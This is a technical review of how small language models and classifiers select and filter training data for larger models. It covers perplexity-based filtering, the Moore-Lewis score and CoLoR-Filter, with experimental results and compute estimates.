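# Small models as selectors and filters of training data for large models

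## How one model comes to choose another model's training data

Developers of large language models collect far more text than they train on. They score each piece and leave out those that score badly. Often another model does the scoring. It is usually small, either a simple classifier that works from the words in the text or a language model a tenth or a hundredth the size of the one being trained. This practice is called data selection or data filtering, and researchers have used forms of it since the 1990s.

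Cost explains much of the preference for small models. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets draw on, held about 250 billion pages in late 2023 and grew by three to five billion a month, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). The scoring model has to run on every candidate page, so a larger model adds to the cost of each one. *Perplexed by Perplexity* (Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues, 2024) adds that the next generation of models will be larger than any that exists now, so only smaller models are available to select its training data.

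### Basic terms

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so the loss is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows as the probability falls. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and is higher for text that the model predicts badly. If a model gives each correct token a probability of one quarter, its average loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as though it were picking at random among four options.

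Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. Model size is usually measured by parameter count. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million (124M) parameters, and the largest version of GPT-3 has 175 billion (175B). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly unlabelled text. Instruction tuning comes afterwards and trains the model to answer requests, using a much smaller set of instructions paired with good responses.

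### From pool to learner

The pool is all the candidate data before selection. A selector scores each item in the pool, a rule decides from the scores which items to keep, and the larger model, called the learner, trains on what remains. Albalak and colleagues call the scoring step a utility function and the deciding step a selection mechanism. They say every method of data selection has these two parts.

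The item a selector scores can be a document, a slice of a document, or one instruction with its response. Most web text has passed some hand-written rules before a selector scores it. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, list typical rules, such as a length limit of 50 to 100,000 words or the removal of near-duplicate pages. These rules involve no trained model, but they determine what is left for the selector to improve.

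Ankner and colleagues split a pool of training data at random into two parts and trained a 125M-parameter model on one of them for 26 billion tokens. This was their reference model, a language model whose loss or perplexity on each text is used to select data. They computed its perplexity on every item in the other part, ranked the items, kept a band of the ranking and trained a new model of 1B or 3B parameters on that band. Their best settings had a selection rate of 50%, meaning they kept half of the items they had scored. They found which half to keep by testing the lowest, middle and highest perplexities, and the best band differed from one pool to another.

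A keep rule can also be partly random. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave each web document a score between 0 and 1 and drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The document was kept if the random number exceeded one minus the score. With the distribution's parameter, α, set to 9, a document with a score of 1 always stays, one with 0.9 stays about 42 times in 100, and one with 0 about once in 512. The aim was to keep mostly high-scoring text but also some that looked unlike the paper's examples of good writing. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced an open training set, used the same rule and found that the share of its data kept fell from 59% at α = 1 to 6% at α = 9. It settled on α = 3, which kept 24%, because that gave the amount of text needed.

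To find out whether a selector has helped, an experimenter needs a random baseline, which is a learner trained on the same amount of data drawn at random from the pool. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that many recent methods did worse than random selection while using more compute, in trials that selected up to 2.5 million examples from pools of up to 5.8 million. A comparison with self-selection, where the learner itself or a model of its size scores the data, measures how much performance the experimenter gives up by using a small selector.

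### Selecting, labelling, generating and trial runs

Small models help large ones in several ways, which the literature does not always distinguish. In selection, the small model decides which existing text the large model trains on, and writes none of that text itself.

In labelling, by contrast, the small model supplies the answers that the large model learns to give. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels performs better than the weaker model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows a procedure from Burns and colleagues (2023), which takes up to 20,000 examples of a task, trains a weak model on half of them, and uses its predictions on the other half as training labels for the strong model. These labels can be poor. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 125M model was trained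 on 30% of the data to predict which of two responses people would prefer. It agreed with human annotators in 62 to 67% of cases, depending on the dataset. Unless a further step discounts the wrong labels, the large model is trained to reproduce them. A selector's mistake lets in a bad document or leaves out a good one, but it doesn't change the text of the documents.

Small models can select training data for large ones, but when a model generates the data, it is usually stronger than the model being trained. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) describes training smaller models on stronger models' responses as common practice, and gives the example of a 4B model trained on the output of gpt-oss-120b.

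The remaining use is the proxy run, a small training run used to predict which dataset will work best for a large one. In RegMix, one of the methods that Xu and colleagues review, researchers train small models on many mixtures of sources, fit a formula to the results, and train the large model on the mixture with the best predicted score. A proxy run measures the small model's final performance and doesn't score individual documents. Several authors also use "proxy" for a small model that scores individual items, which causes some confusion. From here on, this report covers only selection, the scoring of existing items, and mentions proxy runs only where they help to explain it.

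### From n-gram filters to "weak-to-strong"

The early selectors were n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it by counting how often such sequences occur. Lin and colleagues in 1997 and Gao and colleagues in 2002 kept text on which an n-gram model of the desired subject matter had low perplexity. Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, improved on this by rating each sentence by the difference between two such models' scores. They wanted a model of European Parliament language for use in machine translation. They trained one selector on parliamentary proceedings and the other on a random sample of a news archive, about 48 million tokens each, and used both to score all 3.4 billion tokens of the archive. A language model trained on the best-scoring part, less than 7% of the archive, reached a perplexity of 101 on unseen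 parliamentary text, compared with 135 for one trained on the whole archive. Moore and Lewis had not yet tested the effect on translations and called the study preliminary.

In *CCNet*, Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2019, cited in later papers as 2020) extended perplexity scoring to the open web. They trained 5-gram models on Wikipedia in 48 languages, computed each web page's perplexity and split the pages in each language into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail. English word representations learned from the head scored 77.9 on a standard analogy test, against 62.0 for those learned from the tail. Wenzek and colleagues still deleted no pages based on perplexity. Conversational blog comments and specialised forums had fallen in the tail because their vocabulary differs from Wikipedia's, and the researchers thought some of this text might be useful.

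In May 2020, Brown and colleagues used a small model to delete pages from the web crawl used to train GPT-3. The model was a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, and it worked from a page's words. They trained it to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia and books, from raw Common Crawl. Filtering reduced the crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, and the remainder made up 60% of the training mix for models of up to 175B parameters. They justified the filter by a lower loss on samples of text from outside the training distribution.

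In *Selection via Proxy* (2019, also cited as 2020), Coleman, Yeh and colleagues studied how a selector's weakness affects its choices, which none of the work described above had done. They worked mostly with image classifiers. They took existing methods in which a trained model picks out informative examples and replaced the large model with one that needed less compute because it had fewer layers, a simpler design or less training. They traced the idea to Lewis and Catlett, who in 1994 had used a naive Bayes classifier to pick examples for a decision tree, which needed more compute. Half of their work concerned active learning, where the selector picks examples for people to label. The other half is closer to text filtering because it looks for a subset of a dataset that trains the large model as well as the whole dataset does.

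Coleman and colleagues tested whether a small network could choose training data for a large one on CIFAR10, a collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes. The large network had 164 layers and took four hours to train. The small one had 20 layers and took 26 minutes, with an error rate of 7.6%, about 2.5 points worse. They trained the small network on all the images, counted how often it got each image wrong after having got it right, and kept the half with the highest counts. The large network then trained on that half with no significant rise in error, and the entire process took 2 hours and 20 minutes. Networks of different depths ranked the images about as similarly as two runs of the same network with different random seeds, which may explain why the small network's choices worked for the large one.

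On Amazon reviews with ratings from one to five stars, however, selection by the small model did no better than random choice. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it could not remove a substantial share of the data without raising the error. Selection by the large network itself failed in the same way in both cases, which suggests that the cause was the scoring criterion or the dataset rather than the small selector.

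In February 2024, Li, Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to instruction tuning in *Superfiltering* and called it "weak-to-strong data filtering". They used the 124M version of GPT-2 to choose examples for LLaMA2 models of 7B and 13B parameters, and described both Coleman's work and that of Burns and colleagues as related. *Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data*, from the same month, used a 350M model to choose data for a 13B one. Hua, Wu and colleagues (2025) later used the label for pretraining in *AttentionInfluence*, where a 1.3B model chose text for a 7B model and they described the aim as weak-to-strong generalization.

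### In what sense the selector is weak

"Weak" in these papers can mean that the selector has fewer parameters than the learner, has had less training, or does worse at the tasks the learner is for. These often coincide, but not always. Li and colleagues mainly mean size and cost. Moore and Lewis used 4-gram models for both the selectors and the learner, and the selectors were weaker only because they had learned from less text. Coleman and colleagues varied depth and training time separately. On CIFAR100, a similar collection with a hundred classes, cutting the selector's training short hurt some of its choices because the ranking had not yet settled, but a shallower network with full training chose as well as the large one.

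A model that is weak at the learner's tasks can still be a good selector. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a test bed for training sets, compared several model-based filters and got the best results from fastText, a simple classifier that cannot write a sentence or answer a question. It beat filtering by a language model's perplexity. In *InstructDiff* (2026), a 7B-parameter learner averaged 28.4 on mathematics tests with data chosen by a 0.5B selector and 27.6 with a 1.5B selector, compared with 25.8 for random choice and 31.6 when the learner chose its own data. The difference between the two small selectors may be noise, but tripling the selector's size brought no visible improvement, and both did clearly worse than self-selection.

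A small selector may also reproduce a large model's judgements. To build FineWeb-Edu, a widely used set of educational web pages, researchers had a large language model rate pages and then trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings. Hua and colleagues describe classifiers of this kind as a sparse form of distillation, which passes on what a larger model has learned. The supervision is therefore not weak, even though the classifier is small. Hua and colleagues' own selector used no ratings, but it chose from text that had already been through the FineWeb-Edu filter, so most of the credit cannot go to the selector.

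### What success would prove

If a learner improves after a small model has chosen its data, the improvement can be interpreted in two ways. The broad interpretation is that weak supervision has made a strong model more capable, much as Burns and colleagues' weak labels drew out abilities that the labeller lacked. This would matter beyond data engineering because it would suggest that weak judges can keep improving models that have far surpassed them. The narrow interpretation is that a small model can sort existing text well enough for the learner to gain more from a fixed training budget. In that case, everything the learner picks up was already in the pool, sometimes because a strong model put it there. For example, GPT-4 wrote the responses in one of the datasets that Li and colleagues filtered with GPT-2.

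The choice between them depends on whether small models' rankings stay useful as the models being trained get larger, and on whether selection still helps when there is enough compute to train on the text the selector would discard. Xu and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still list as an open question when judgements made with little compute carry over to a larger model, and they call the evidence for transfer across scales "so far only empirical".

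## Scoring text by a small model's perplexity

The simplest selector of this kind is a single small language model that scores each text by how badly it predicts that text, so nobody has to label texts as good or bad. The main evidence that this works for training a much larger model comes from Ankner and colleagues, who presented a first version of their study at a 2024 workshop and the full version at ICLR 2025.

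### The procedure

Ankner and colleagues used a 125M reference model to rank the part of the pool it had not trained on, and trained learners of 1B and 3B parameters on one band of that ranking. For a text x with |x| tokens, they computed:

NLL(x) = −(1/|x|) × Σ log₂ P(token | all earlier tokens in x)

perplexity(x) = 2^NLL(x)

NLL, or negative log-likelihood, is the average loss per token. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. With base-2 logarithms, the losses are 1, 2, 3 and 2, so their average is 2 and the perplexity is 2² = 4. Natural logarithms give the same perplexity if e replaces 2 as the base of the power.

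At a selection rate of 50%, the low band is the half of the texts with the lowest perplexities, the high band is the half with the highest, and the middle band runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile.

The meaning of a perplexity score depends on the reference model's training data. CCNet used a model trained on Wikipedia, so low perplexity meant that a page resembled Wikipedia. Ankner and colleagues trained their reference model on a random sample of the pool being filtered. They describe its perplexity as closer to an estimate of a text's difficulty, so they had no reason to assume in advance that low perplexity was good.

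### Results on the Pile and Dolma

They tested the method on two pools, the Pile and Dolma. The Pile combines 22 sources, including legal text, code and scientific papers, and only about 16% of it comes from general web scrapes. Dolma has seven sources, and about 81% of it comes from Common Crawl. Each learner trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio known as "Chinchilla optimal" after an earlier study of how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. As a random baseline, other learners trained for just as long on unfiltered data.

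Ankner and colleagues then tested the learners on 33 tests in five groups. They adjusted each accuracy for guessing, using (a − g)/(1 − g), where a is the learner's accuracy and g is the accuracy expected from random answers. A learner that gets 40% of four-choice questions right therefore scores 20 out of 100. The averages below weight the five groups equally.

| Learner | Pool | Band kept | Average, unfiltered | Average, selected | Gain | Reduction in steps to match baseline | Symbolic problem solving |
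|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Pile | high | 13.73 | 15.62 | 1.89 | 1.31 times | 3.53 → 3.36 |
| 3B | Pile | high | 18.63 | 20.67 | 2.04 | 1.45 times | 4.88 → 2.91 |
| 1B | Dolma | middle | 13.84 | 15.35 | 1.51 | 1.29 times | 3.58 → 3.44 |
| 3B | Dolma | middle | 19.20 | 19.79 | 0.59 | 1.14 times | 4.40 → 3.30 |

Learners trained on the selected data had higher average scores in all four comparisons. On the Pile the gain held up as the learner grew, but on Dolma it fell from 1.51 points to 0.59. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The best results for a 3B learner were smaller in the workshop version, with a 1.35% improvement in average accuracy and 1.36 times fewer steps.

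Choosing the wrong perplexity band can lower a model's average score by more than the best band raises it. A 1B learner trained on the low band of the Pile averaged 9.56, more than four points below the baseline. The middle band, which worked best on Dolma, scored 0.23 points below the baseline on the Pile. The selection rate mattered less. With the best band, rates of 25%, 50% and 75% all beat the baseline, though on the Pile the gain shrank to about half a point at 75%.

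Ankner and colleagues have no theory that predicts the right band for a new pool, so they found it by training 1B learners on each candidate band and comparing their test scores. They then used the same tests to measure the gain, so the 1B results probably overstate it somewhat. The 3B results are better evidence because the researchers reused the 1B settings without retuning them.

### What the averages hide

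Symbolic problem solving, which covers arithmetic, logic and algorithms, got worse in all four comparisons. The losses were small at 1B, but at 3B the learner lost about 40% of its baseline score on the Pile and 25% on Dolma. These scores are close to chance, so noise could account for part of the drop, but the direction was the same each time.

The change in the mix of sources is a likely explanation. Selection nearly doubled the shares of the Pile's two general web sources and cut those of GitHub code, arXiv papers and biomedical papers from PubMed Central by at least two-thirds each. Code is repetitive and fairly easy to predict, so keeping only high-perplexity text removes much of it. Ankner and colleagues recommend further work on how models trained on the selected data perform in the fields that selection cuts back.

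This also makes the gain on the Pile harder to interpret. Part of it may come from training on more ordinary web prose, which could help with tests of general knowledge and common sense regardless of which web pages the selector picks. Training a learner on a random sample with the new mix of sources would have separated the effect of the mix from the effect of choosing particular documents, but the baseline kept the original mix.

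Longer training did not increase the benefit, although Ankner and colleagues had expected it might. When they trained 1B models on 130 billion tokens, five times the Chinchilla amount, the gain fell from 1.89 to 1.74 points on the Pile and from 1.51 to 0.84 on Dolma. The Dolma result matters because models meant for wide use are commonly trained past the Chinchilla amount. It also fits the conclusion of *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to poor data.

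Selection may also fail to help when the pool is too small. If a learner needs 20 billion tokens and the pool has 10 billion, it goes through the pool twice. If the selector discards half the pool, the learner has to go through the remainder four times. Ankner and colleagues varied the pool size and found that selection still helped when training without it took up to two passes over the pool. Beyond that, the extra repetition cancelled the benefit. Selected and unselected text both began to lose value after about four passes.

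### When a larger reference model chose better

Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, used the same score a year earlier and reached a less favourable conclusion about small selectors. They compared reference models of 124M, 6B, 13B and 52B parameters on a 7.6-billion-token sample of Common Crawl that had already passed rule-based filters. They kept between 10% and 70% of the sample, from the bottom, middle or top of the perplexity ranking, and trained a new 124M model on each selection. They judged each selection by the new model's perplexity on 266 million unseen tokens from the same crawl.

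Selecting the middle band worked best, and the 52B model was the best selector. A learner trained on the middle half of the 52B model's ranking had a perplexity 0.97% lower than one trained on the whole pool. The best result with the 52B selector was 2.2% better than the best with the 124M selector, which implies that even the 124M model's best selection was slightly worse than no selection. Marion and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at ranking data usefully.

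But those selectors differed in more than size. The three large ones were finished models from Cohere, an AI company, and had trained on far more text than the 124M model. Marion and colleagues' results suggest that a selector's training data matters. When they trained one 124M reference model on Wikipedia and another on Common Crawl, the Wikipedia model's best selection gave a perplexity 0.69% lower. They also did not test a small selector with a larger learner. The 124M model chose data only for learners of its own size, and the 52B selector chose the data for the 1.5B learner.

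Another explanation for the disagreement, from Ankner and colleagues, is that test perplexity is the wrong measure. Selection changes the mix of text the learner trains on but not the mix in the test text, so a learner can predict the test text less well and still answer questions better. On the Pile, their 1B learner's test perplexity worsened from 7.83 to 8.51, while its average score on the 33 tasks rose by 1.89 points. On Dolma, its perplexity worsened from 13.53 to 14.33 and its average rose by 1.51 points. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) raise a broader doubt about using perplexity to compare models.

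The explanation convincingly shows how a small selector could look useless in the earlier study and still be useful. But Ankner and colleagues used only 125M reference models, so they did not show that a small selector is as good as a large one. Marion and colleagues tested some learners on GLUE, a set of language classification tasks, but the only perplexity selector in those tests was the 52B model. Since neither study compares a small and a large selector on downstream tasks, both conclusions could be true.

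Repetition may also have contributed. Marion and colleagues trained their 124M learners on 33 billion tokens, about 4.4 passes over the full pool, so a learner restricted to half the pool made nearly nine passes over its data. In Ankner and colleagues' experiments, the benefit had disappeared by that many passes. The 52B model's choices still helped despite the repetition, which suggests that its ranking was better, though its additional training data could be the reason.

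### What the scoring costs

Even if a larger selector chooses better, it may not be worth the compute. The estimate below is original to this report. It uses the common approximation that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token and scoring takes 2, because scoring needs only a forward pass. The learner has 3 billion parameters and trains on 60 billion tokens. At a selection rate of 50%, the selector has to score 120 billion tokens.

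| Step | Operations | Share of the learner's run |
|---|---|---|
| Train the 3B learner on 60B tokens | 1.08 × 10²¹ | 100% |
| Train the 125M reference model on 26B tokens | 1.95 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8% |
| Score 120B tokens with the 125M model | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8% |
| Score 120B tokens with a 3B model | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 66.7% |

Training and running the small reference model takes about 5% of the compute used to train the learner. Scoring alone would take about 67% with a 3B model, and more than eleven times the learner's training compute with a 52B model like Marion and colleagues'. In general, scoring compute as a share of the learner's training compute is the selector's size divided by the learner's size, divided again by three times the fraction of the pool kept. Keeping a smaller fraction therefore takes more compute, because the selector must score more text for each token it keeps.

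On the Pile, the 3B learner matched the baseline's score in about 69% of the steps. Including the 125M reference model, the total compute was about 73% of the baseline's. On Dolma, the total was about 92%. If a 3B selector had saved the same share of steps on the Pile, the total would have been about 115%, which is more than training without selection.

Finding the best perplexity band also takes compute. A 1B learner trained on 20 billion tokens takes about 11% as much compute as the 3B run, so testing all three bands takes about a third of that run's compute and cancels the whole saving. The search is worthwhile mainly when the final learner is much larger. For a 30B learner trained on 600 billion tokens, the same three runs would take about 0.3% of the total compute. That assumes the best band for a 1B learner is also best for a 30B one, but Ankner and colleagues tested this kind of transfer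 only up to 3B.

### What perplexity confuses

A text can be hard to predict for several reasons, and only some of them make it worth training on. The loss on a token has two parts:

−log P(token | context) = −log P(token) − log [P(token | context) / P(token)]

The first part is large when the token is rare in the pool. The second reduces the loss when the context makes the token more likely. Suppose a technical term makes up one token in 1,000 overall but has a probability of one in 10 given the preceding words. In natural logarithms, its rarity contributes 6.9 and the context subtracts 4.6, leaving a loss of 2.3.

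High perplexity can come from unusual words, from a context that gives little help, or from both. A page of garbled characters, which is noise, scores high, but so may a page in Finnish, which is rare in an English pool, or a dense mathematical proof, which is difficult. A filter can't distinguish these cases by perplexity alone. Subtracting a second model's loss, as Moore and Lewis did, removes some of the loss that the two models share, including part of the effect of rare words.

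Low perplexity is just as ambiguous. A clear explanation of a familiar subject may score low, but so will a page that repeats one sentence fifty times, since the model can predict the later copies from the earlier ones. Legal boilerplate also scores low. The sample texts that Marion and colleagues print from their 52B ranking include several nearly identical clauses from websites' terms of use, and a model gains little from training on such clauses repeatedly.

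This may be why the best band changes from pool to pool. In the Pile, highly regular text such as code probably fills much of the low end, and curated sources leave less garbage at the high end. Dolma is mostly web pages, so its high end probably contains more broken text, which would make the middle band safer. Ankner and colleagues' data are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

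Later work has mostly handled this ambiguity by discarding text at both extremes of perplexity. *SynthCoder* (2025), which trains models to complete code, discards the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. It treats the lowest as material the model has already learned and the highest as more likely to contain errors. Because perplexity depends on the model, it builds a separate training set for each model family. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a perplexity range only as a quick first check, before a more compute-intensive calculation of how each text would change the model. *AutoData* (2026) includes Ankner and colleagues' method as a baseline, with a 0.5B scorer and the middle band of perplexity, since its pool had already been heavily filtered.

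Perplexity has not done well in some recent comparisons. *OPUS* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports average scores over ten tests of 38.94 for perplexity selection and 41.43 for its own method. For code, *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares perplexity with an estimate of how much each training sample affects performance on a given test. On a set of Java problems, samples with low or high perplexity looked more useful than those in between. On one set of Python problems, estimated usefulness rose steadily with perplexity. The differences were so small that the paper concludes perplexity is ineffective for finding the most useful samples.

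### Counting words instead

If perplexity works mainly by catching broken text, a much simpler selector might do as well. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, tested one that contains no neural network at all. They count how often each token occurs in the pool and divide by the total number of tokens. This gives the token's prior, its probability before anything is known about the context. For each document they then calculate two figures:

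mean = average of log P(token) over the document

spread = standard deviation of P(token) over the document

Seo and colleagues find the medians of the mean and the spread across the pool, then discard the documents furthest from either median. The mean corresponds to the rarity part of the loss in the formula above. The spread is a rough substitute for the context part, though they say it aligns only weakly with that part.

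The method relies on the fact that well-formed sentences mix very common grammatical words, such as "the" and "is", with less common content words in fairly stable proportions. In Dolma, documents with an extremely high mean were mostly line breaks and spaces, while those with an extremely low mean were full of special characters or languages other than English. Many documents with an unusual spread were lists of nouns that formed no sentences. When Seo and colleagues marked the most extreme 10% of documents by each measure, nearly half of the outliers by mean were also outliers by perplexity.

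They then compared the filters on a 6-billion-token part of Dolma, with each filter keeping half the data. The perplexity filter used a 137M reference model and kept text with mid-range perplexity. A 1.5B model averaged 5.78 on 20 tests when trained on unfiltered data, 8.22 with the perplexity filter and 9.20 with the word-frequency filter. For a 137M model, the averages were 4.96, 5.26 and 6.65, in the same order. The word-frequency filter also stayed ahead in runs with a 3B model and up to 12 billion training tokens. These runs are short by current standards, and the scores are low.

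With the 1.5B learner, perplexity selection was slightly ahead of the frequency filter on world knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. The frequency filter's overall lead came from language understanding, where it scored 10.31 against 7.34, and symbolic problem solving, where it scored 11.13 against 7.91. Unfiltered data scored higher than both on the symbolic tests, at 13.22. Perplexity selection's weakness on symbolic problem solving also appears in Ankner and colleagues' tables, but it is much larger here.

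When Seo and colleagues filtered a pool that was mostly code, perplexity selection raised the 1.5B learner's average on six symbolic tests from 9.51 to 11.21, and the frequency filter raised it to 12.03. This supports the idea that the damage in a mixed pool comes from discarding code and mathematics altogether, rather than from picking bad examples of them. But the evidence is weak, because perplexity selection slightly lowered the 137M learner's average in the same experiment.

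Filtering by word frequencies is much faster than filtering by perplexity, but the gap is smaller than Seo and colleagues report. They give 216 GPU hours for perplexity filtering and 0.25 hours for word frequencies, and describe their method as about 1,000 times faster. However, the 216 hours is the total across eight GPUs, while the 0.25 hours is elapsed time on CPUs. The perplexity filter took 27 hours of elapsed time, so the word-frequency method is closer to 100 times faster. Training the reference model took about three quarters of those 27 hours, and the model could be reused on other text from a similar source.

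Filters based on word frequencies still confuse rare text with noise. Seo and colleagues mixed Chinese Wikipedia articles into the English pool. When the amount of Chinese text was 1% of the English, the filter classed nearly all of it as outliers. Above 20%, it flagged Chinese articles no more often than random selection would. They regard this dependence on quantity as an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a few pages, but it is a drawback for a developer who wants to keep a small amount of valuable text in an uncommon language.

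The filter also passes nonsense that has the usual balance of common and uncommon words, which perplexity is better at catching. It cannot detect well-formed text that is too easy or too difficult for the learner, either. Seo and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and think that fixing the second would require computing perplexity with the learner itself, since the text that is difficult for a small reference model may differ from the text that is difficult for a much larger one.

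## Scoring text by the difference between two small models

A model's loss on a text measures how predictable the text is, but not whether it suits a particular purpose. A recipe and a court ruling may have the same perplexity, and which to keep depends on whether the large model is meant for cooking or law. Training the small model on examples of the target text only partly solves this problem, because its loss is still higher on rare names and lower on simple sentences, whatever the subject. Subtracting the loss of a second small model, trained on general text, removes much of the difficulty unrelated to the purpose.

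### The Moore-Lewis score

Moore and Lewis gave each sentence s the score

score(s) = H_I(s) − H_N(s)

H_I(s) is the average loss per word under the in-domain model, and H_N(s) is the average loss per word under the general model, which was trained on a random sample of the pool. Sentences that scored below a threshold were kept. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Invented text | Loss, in-domain model | Loss, general model | Score |
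|---|---|---|---|
| On target: a technical speech on fishing quotas | 4.6 | 6.1 | −1.5 |
| Off target: a simple football report | 4.1 | 3.0 | +1.1 |
| Noise: a string of garbled characters | 9.0 | 8.9 | +0.1 |

The in-domain model alone would rank the football report above the speech, because the report's sentences are easy to predict even for a model trained only on parliamentary debates. Ranking by the difference between the two models' scores puts the speech first. The garbled text scores near zero because both models predict it about equally badly. It still ranks above the football report, so the threshold has to be strict enough to exclude noise.

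Moore and Lewis justified the score with Bayes' rule. Suppose the pool contains a hidden part that is just like the in-domain text. The probability that a sentence belongs to it is

P(hidden part | s) = P(s | in-domain) × P(hidden part) / P(s | pool)

P(hidden part) is the same for every sentence, so only the ratio of the other two probabilities affects the ranking. The score is the negative logarithm of that ratio, divided by the sentence's length. Dividing by length was essential because the undivided score had a correlation of −0.92 with length in a sample of 1,000 sentences. Selecting by the undivided score favoured very short sentences and did not do significantly better than random choice.

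In Moore and Lewis's experiment with parliamentary text, selecting by the difference between the two models' scores worked better than selecting by the in-domain model alone. The in-domain model's best selection, 36% of the news archive, gave a perplexity of 124, compared with 101 for the difference. *Data Selection with Fewer Words* (Axelrod, 2015) reports that using a bilingual version of the score to select 1 to 20% of the training data produces smaller, faster and often better translation systems.

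The score can rank sentences only when the target and the pool differ. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) points out that if both come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero.

### CoLoR-Filter

Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CoLoR-Filter*, derived a very similar score from a different starting point. They wanted to find the set S of n texts that would best prepare a learner to predict some target data D. This means minimising −log P(D | S). Doing so directly would require training a model on every possible set, so they used Bayes' rule to rewrite it:

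−log P(D | S) = −log P(S | D) + log P(S) − log P(D)

The last term doesn't depend on S, so they dropped it. The other two compare how well a model predicts the candidate texts with and without the target data. Two models are now enough to score any number of candidates.

The exact calculation would average over all possible models, so Brandfonbrener and colleagues simplified it. They used one trained model for each term, and gave both models the same general training first. They also treated the texts as independent, which makes the score of a set the sum of its texts' scores. The procedure is then:

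1. Train a small model on a sample of the pool.
2. Copy it and train the copy further on the target data.
3. Draw τ × n texts at random from the pool and compute each text's loss under both models.
4. Subtract the original model's loss from the copy's, and keep the n texts with the lowest results.

The selection rate is 1/τ. The main change from Moore and Lewis is that the target model starts as a copy of the general one, so a small amount of target data can build on what the model has already learned.

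The loss on a selected text often doesn't fall, even though the name stands for "conditional loss reduction". Further training on the target made the copy worse at predicting most web text, so many of the selected texts are those whose loss rose least. With books as the target, a passage of dialogue from the best 3% of the pool scored 0.40, an advertisement near the median scored 0.73, and a block of badly encoded text scored 5.45. Noise therefore doesn't always cancel out as it does in the invented example.

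Because it treats texts as independent, the score also does nothing to encourage variety. Brandfonbrener and colleagues relied partly on the earlier removal of duplicates from their pool, a cleaned set of web pages called C4.

### Results, and transfer to a larger learner

Both selectors had 150M parameters, and the general one was trained on 3.1 billion tokens of C4. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried two targets: 25 million tokens of books from Project Gutenberg, and 7.4 million tokens of training questions, with correct answers, from eight multiple-choice tests of science, common sense and reading. They measured the results on books and questions that were not used to train the selectors.

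The table shows the average accuracy of 150M learners on the eight tests. The selection rate was 1/16, and every learner except the one in the second row trained on 3.1 billion tokens.

| How the data was chosen | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 46.3 |
| Random, 8 times as much data | 47.1 |
| Loss of the target-trained copy alone | 46.0 |
| DSIR | 48.3 |
| CoLoR-Filter | 49.1 |

Without the subtraction, selection was no better than random choice. DSIR, an earlier method that uses no language model, compares how often short word sequences occur in the target and in the pool. It achieved about 70% of CoLoR-Filter's gain. CoLoR-Filter's gain was uneven across tests. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 44.4 to 51.8, while accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 58.8 to 54.3. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give BoolQ little weight because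 eight times as much random data didn't improve it either.

Training on data selected by CoLoR-Filter also gave a lower loss on books than training on eight times as much random data. After every learner had trained further on the book sample, the loss on unseen books was 3.258 with filtered data, 3.357 with eight times as much random data and 3.441 with the same amount of random data. The model with a loss of 3.441 is equivalent to the target-trained selector, so the learner trained on filtered data outperformed that selector on books, although both were the same size.

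The researchers then used the 150M selectors to choose data for learners of 1.2B parameters. Stricter selection left less text, because C4 ran out.

| Selection rate | Training tokens | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25B | 53.1 |
| 1/7 | 25B | 56.5 |
| 1/16 | 10B | 57.6 |
| 1/32 | 5B | 55.8 |
| 1/64 | 2.5B | 54.6 |

Data chosen by the small selectors helped a learner eight times their size. In the best cases, the learner matched the random baseline with 25 times less data on books and 11 times less on the eight tests. The saving in compute was smaller. At a selection rate of 1/16, the learner matched the baseline with about a fifth of the baseline's compute on books and 38% on the tests, including the compute used for the selectors. Scoring the pool took about twice as much compute as training the learner.

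Brandfonbrener and colleagues did not try a 1.2B selector, so their results don't show how much a larger selector would have added. After the 1.2B learners trained further on the test questions, the learner with filtered data had still needed far less data but was no longer more accurate. It averaged 60.8 with 2.6 billion filtered tokens, against 61.6 for the learner with 25 billion random tokens.

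### Subtracting from the learner's own loss

A score computed before training can't take account of what the learner has picked up since. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, dealt with this by using the learner itself as one of the two models:

reducible holdout loss = learner's current loss − reference model's loss

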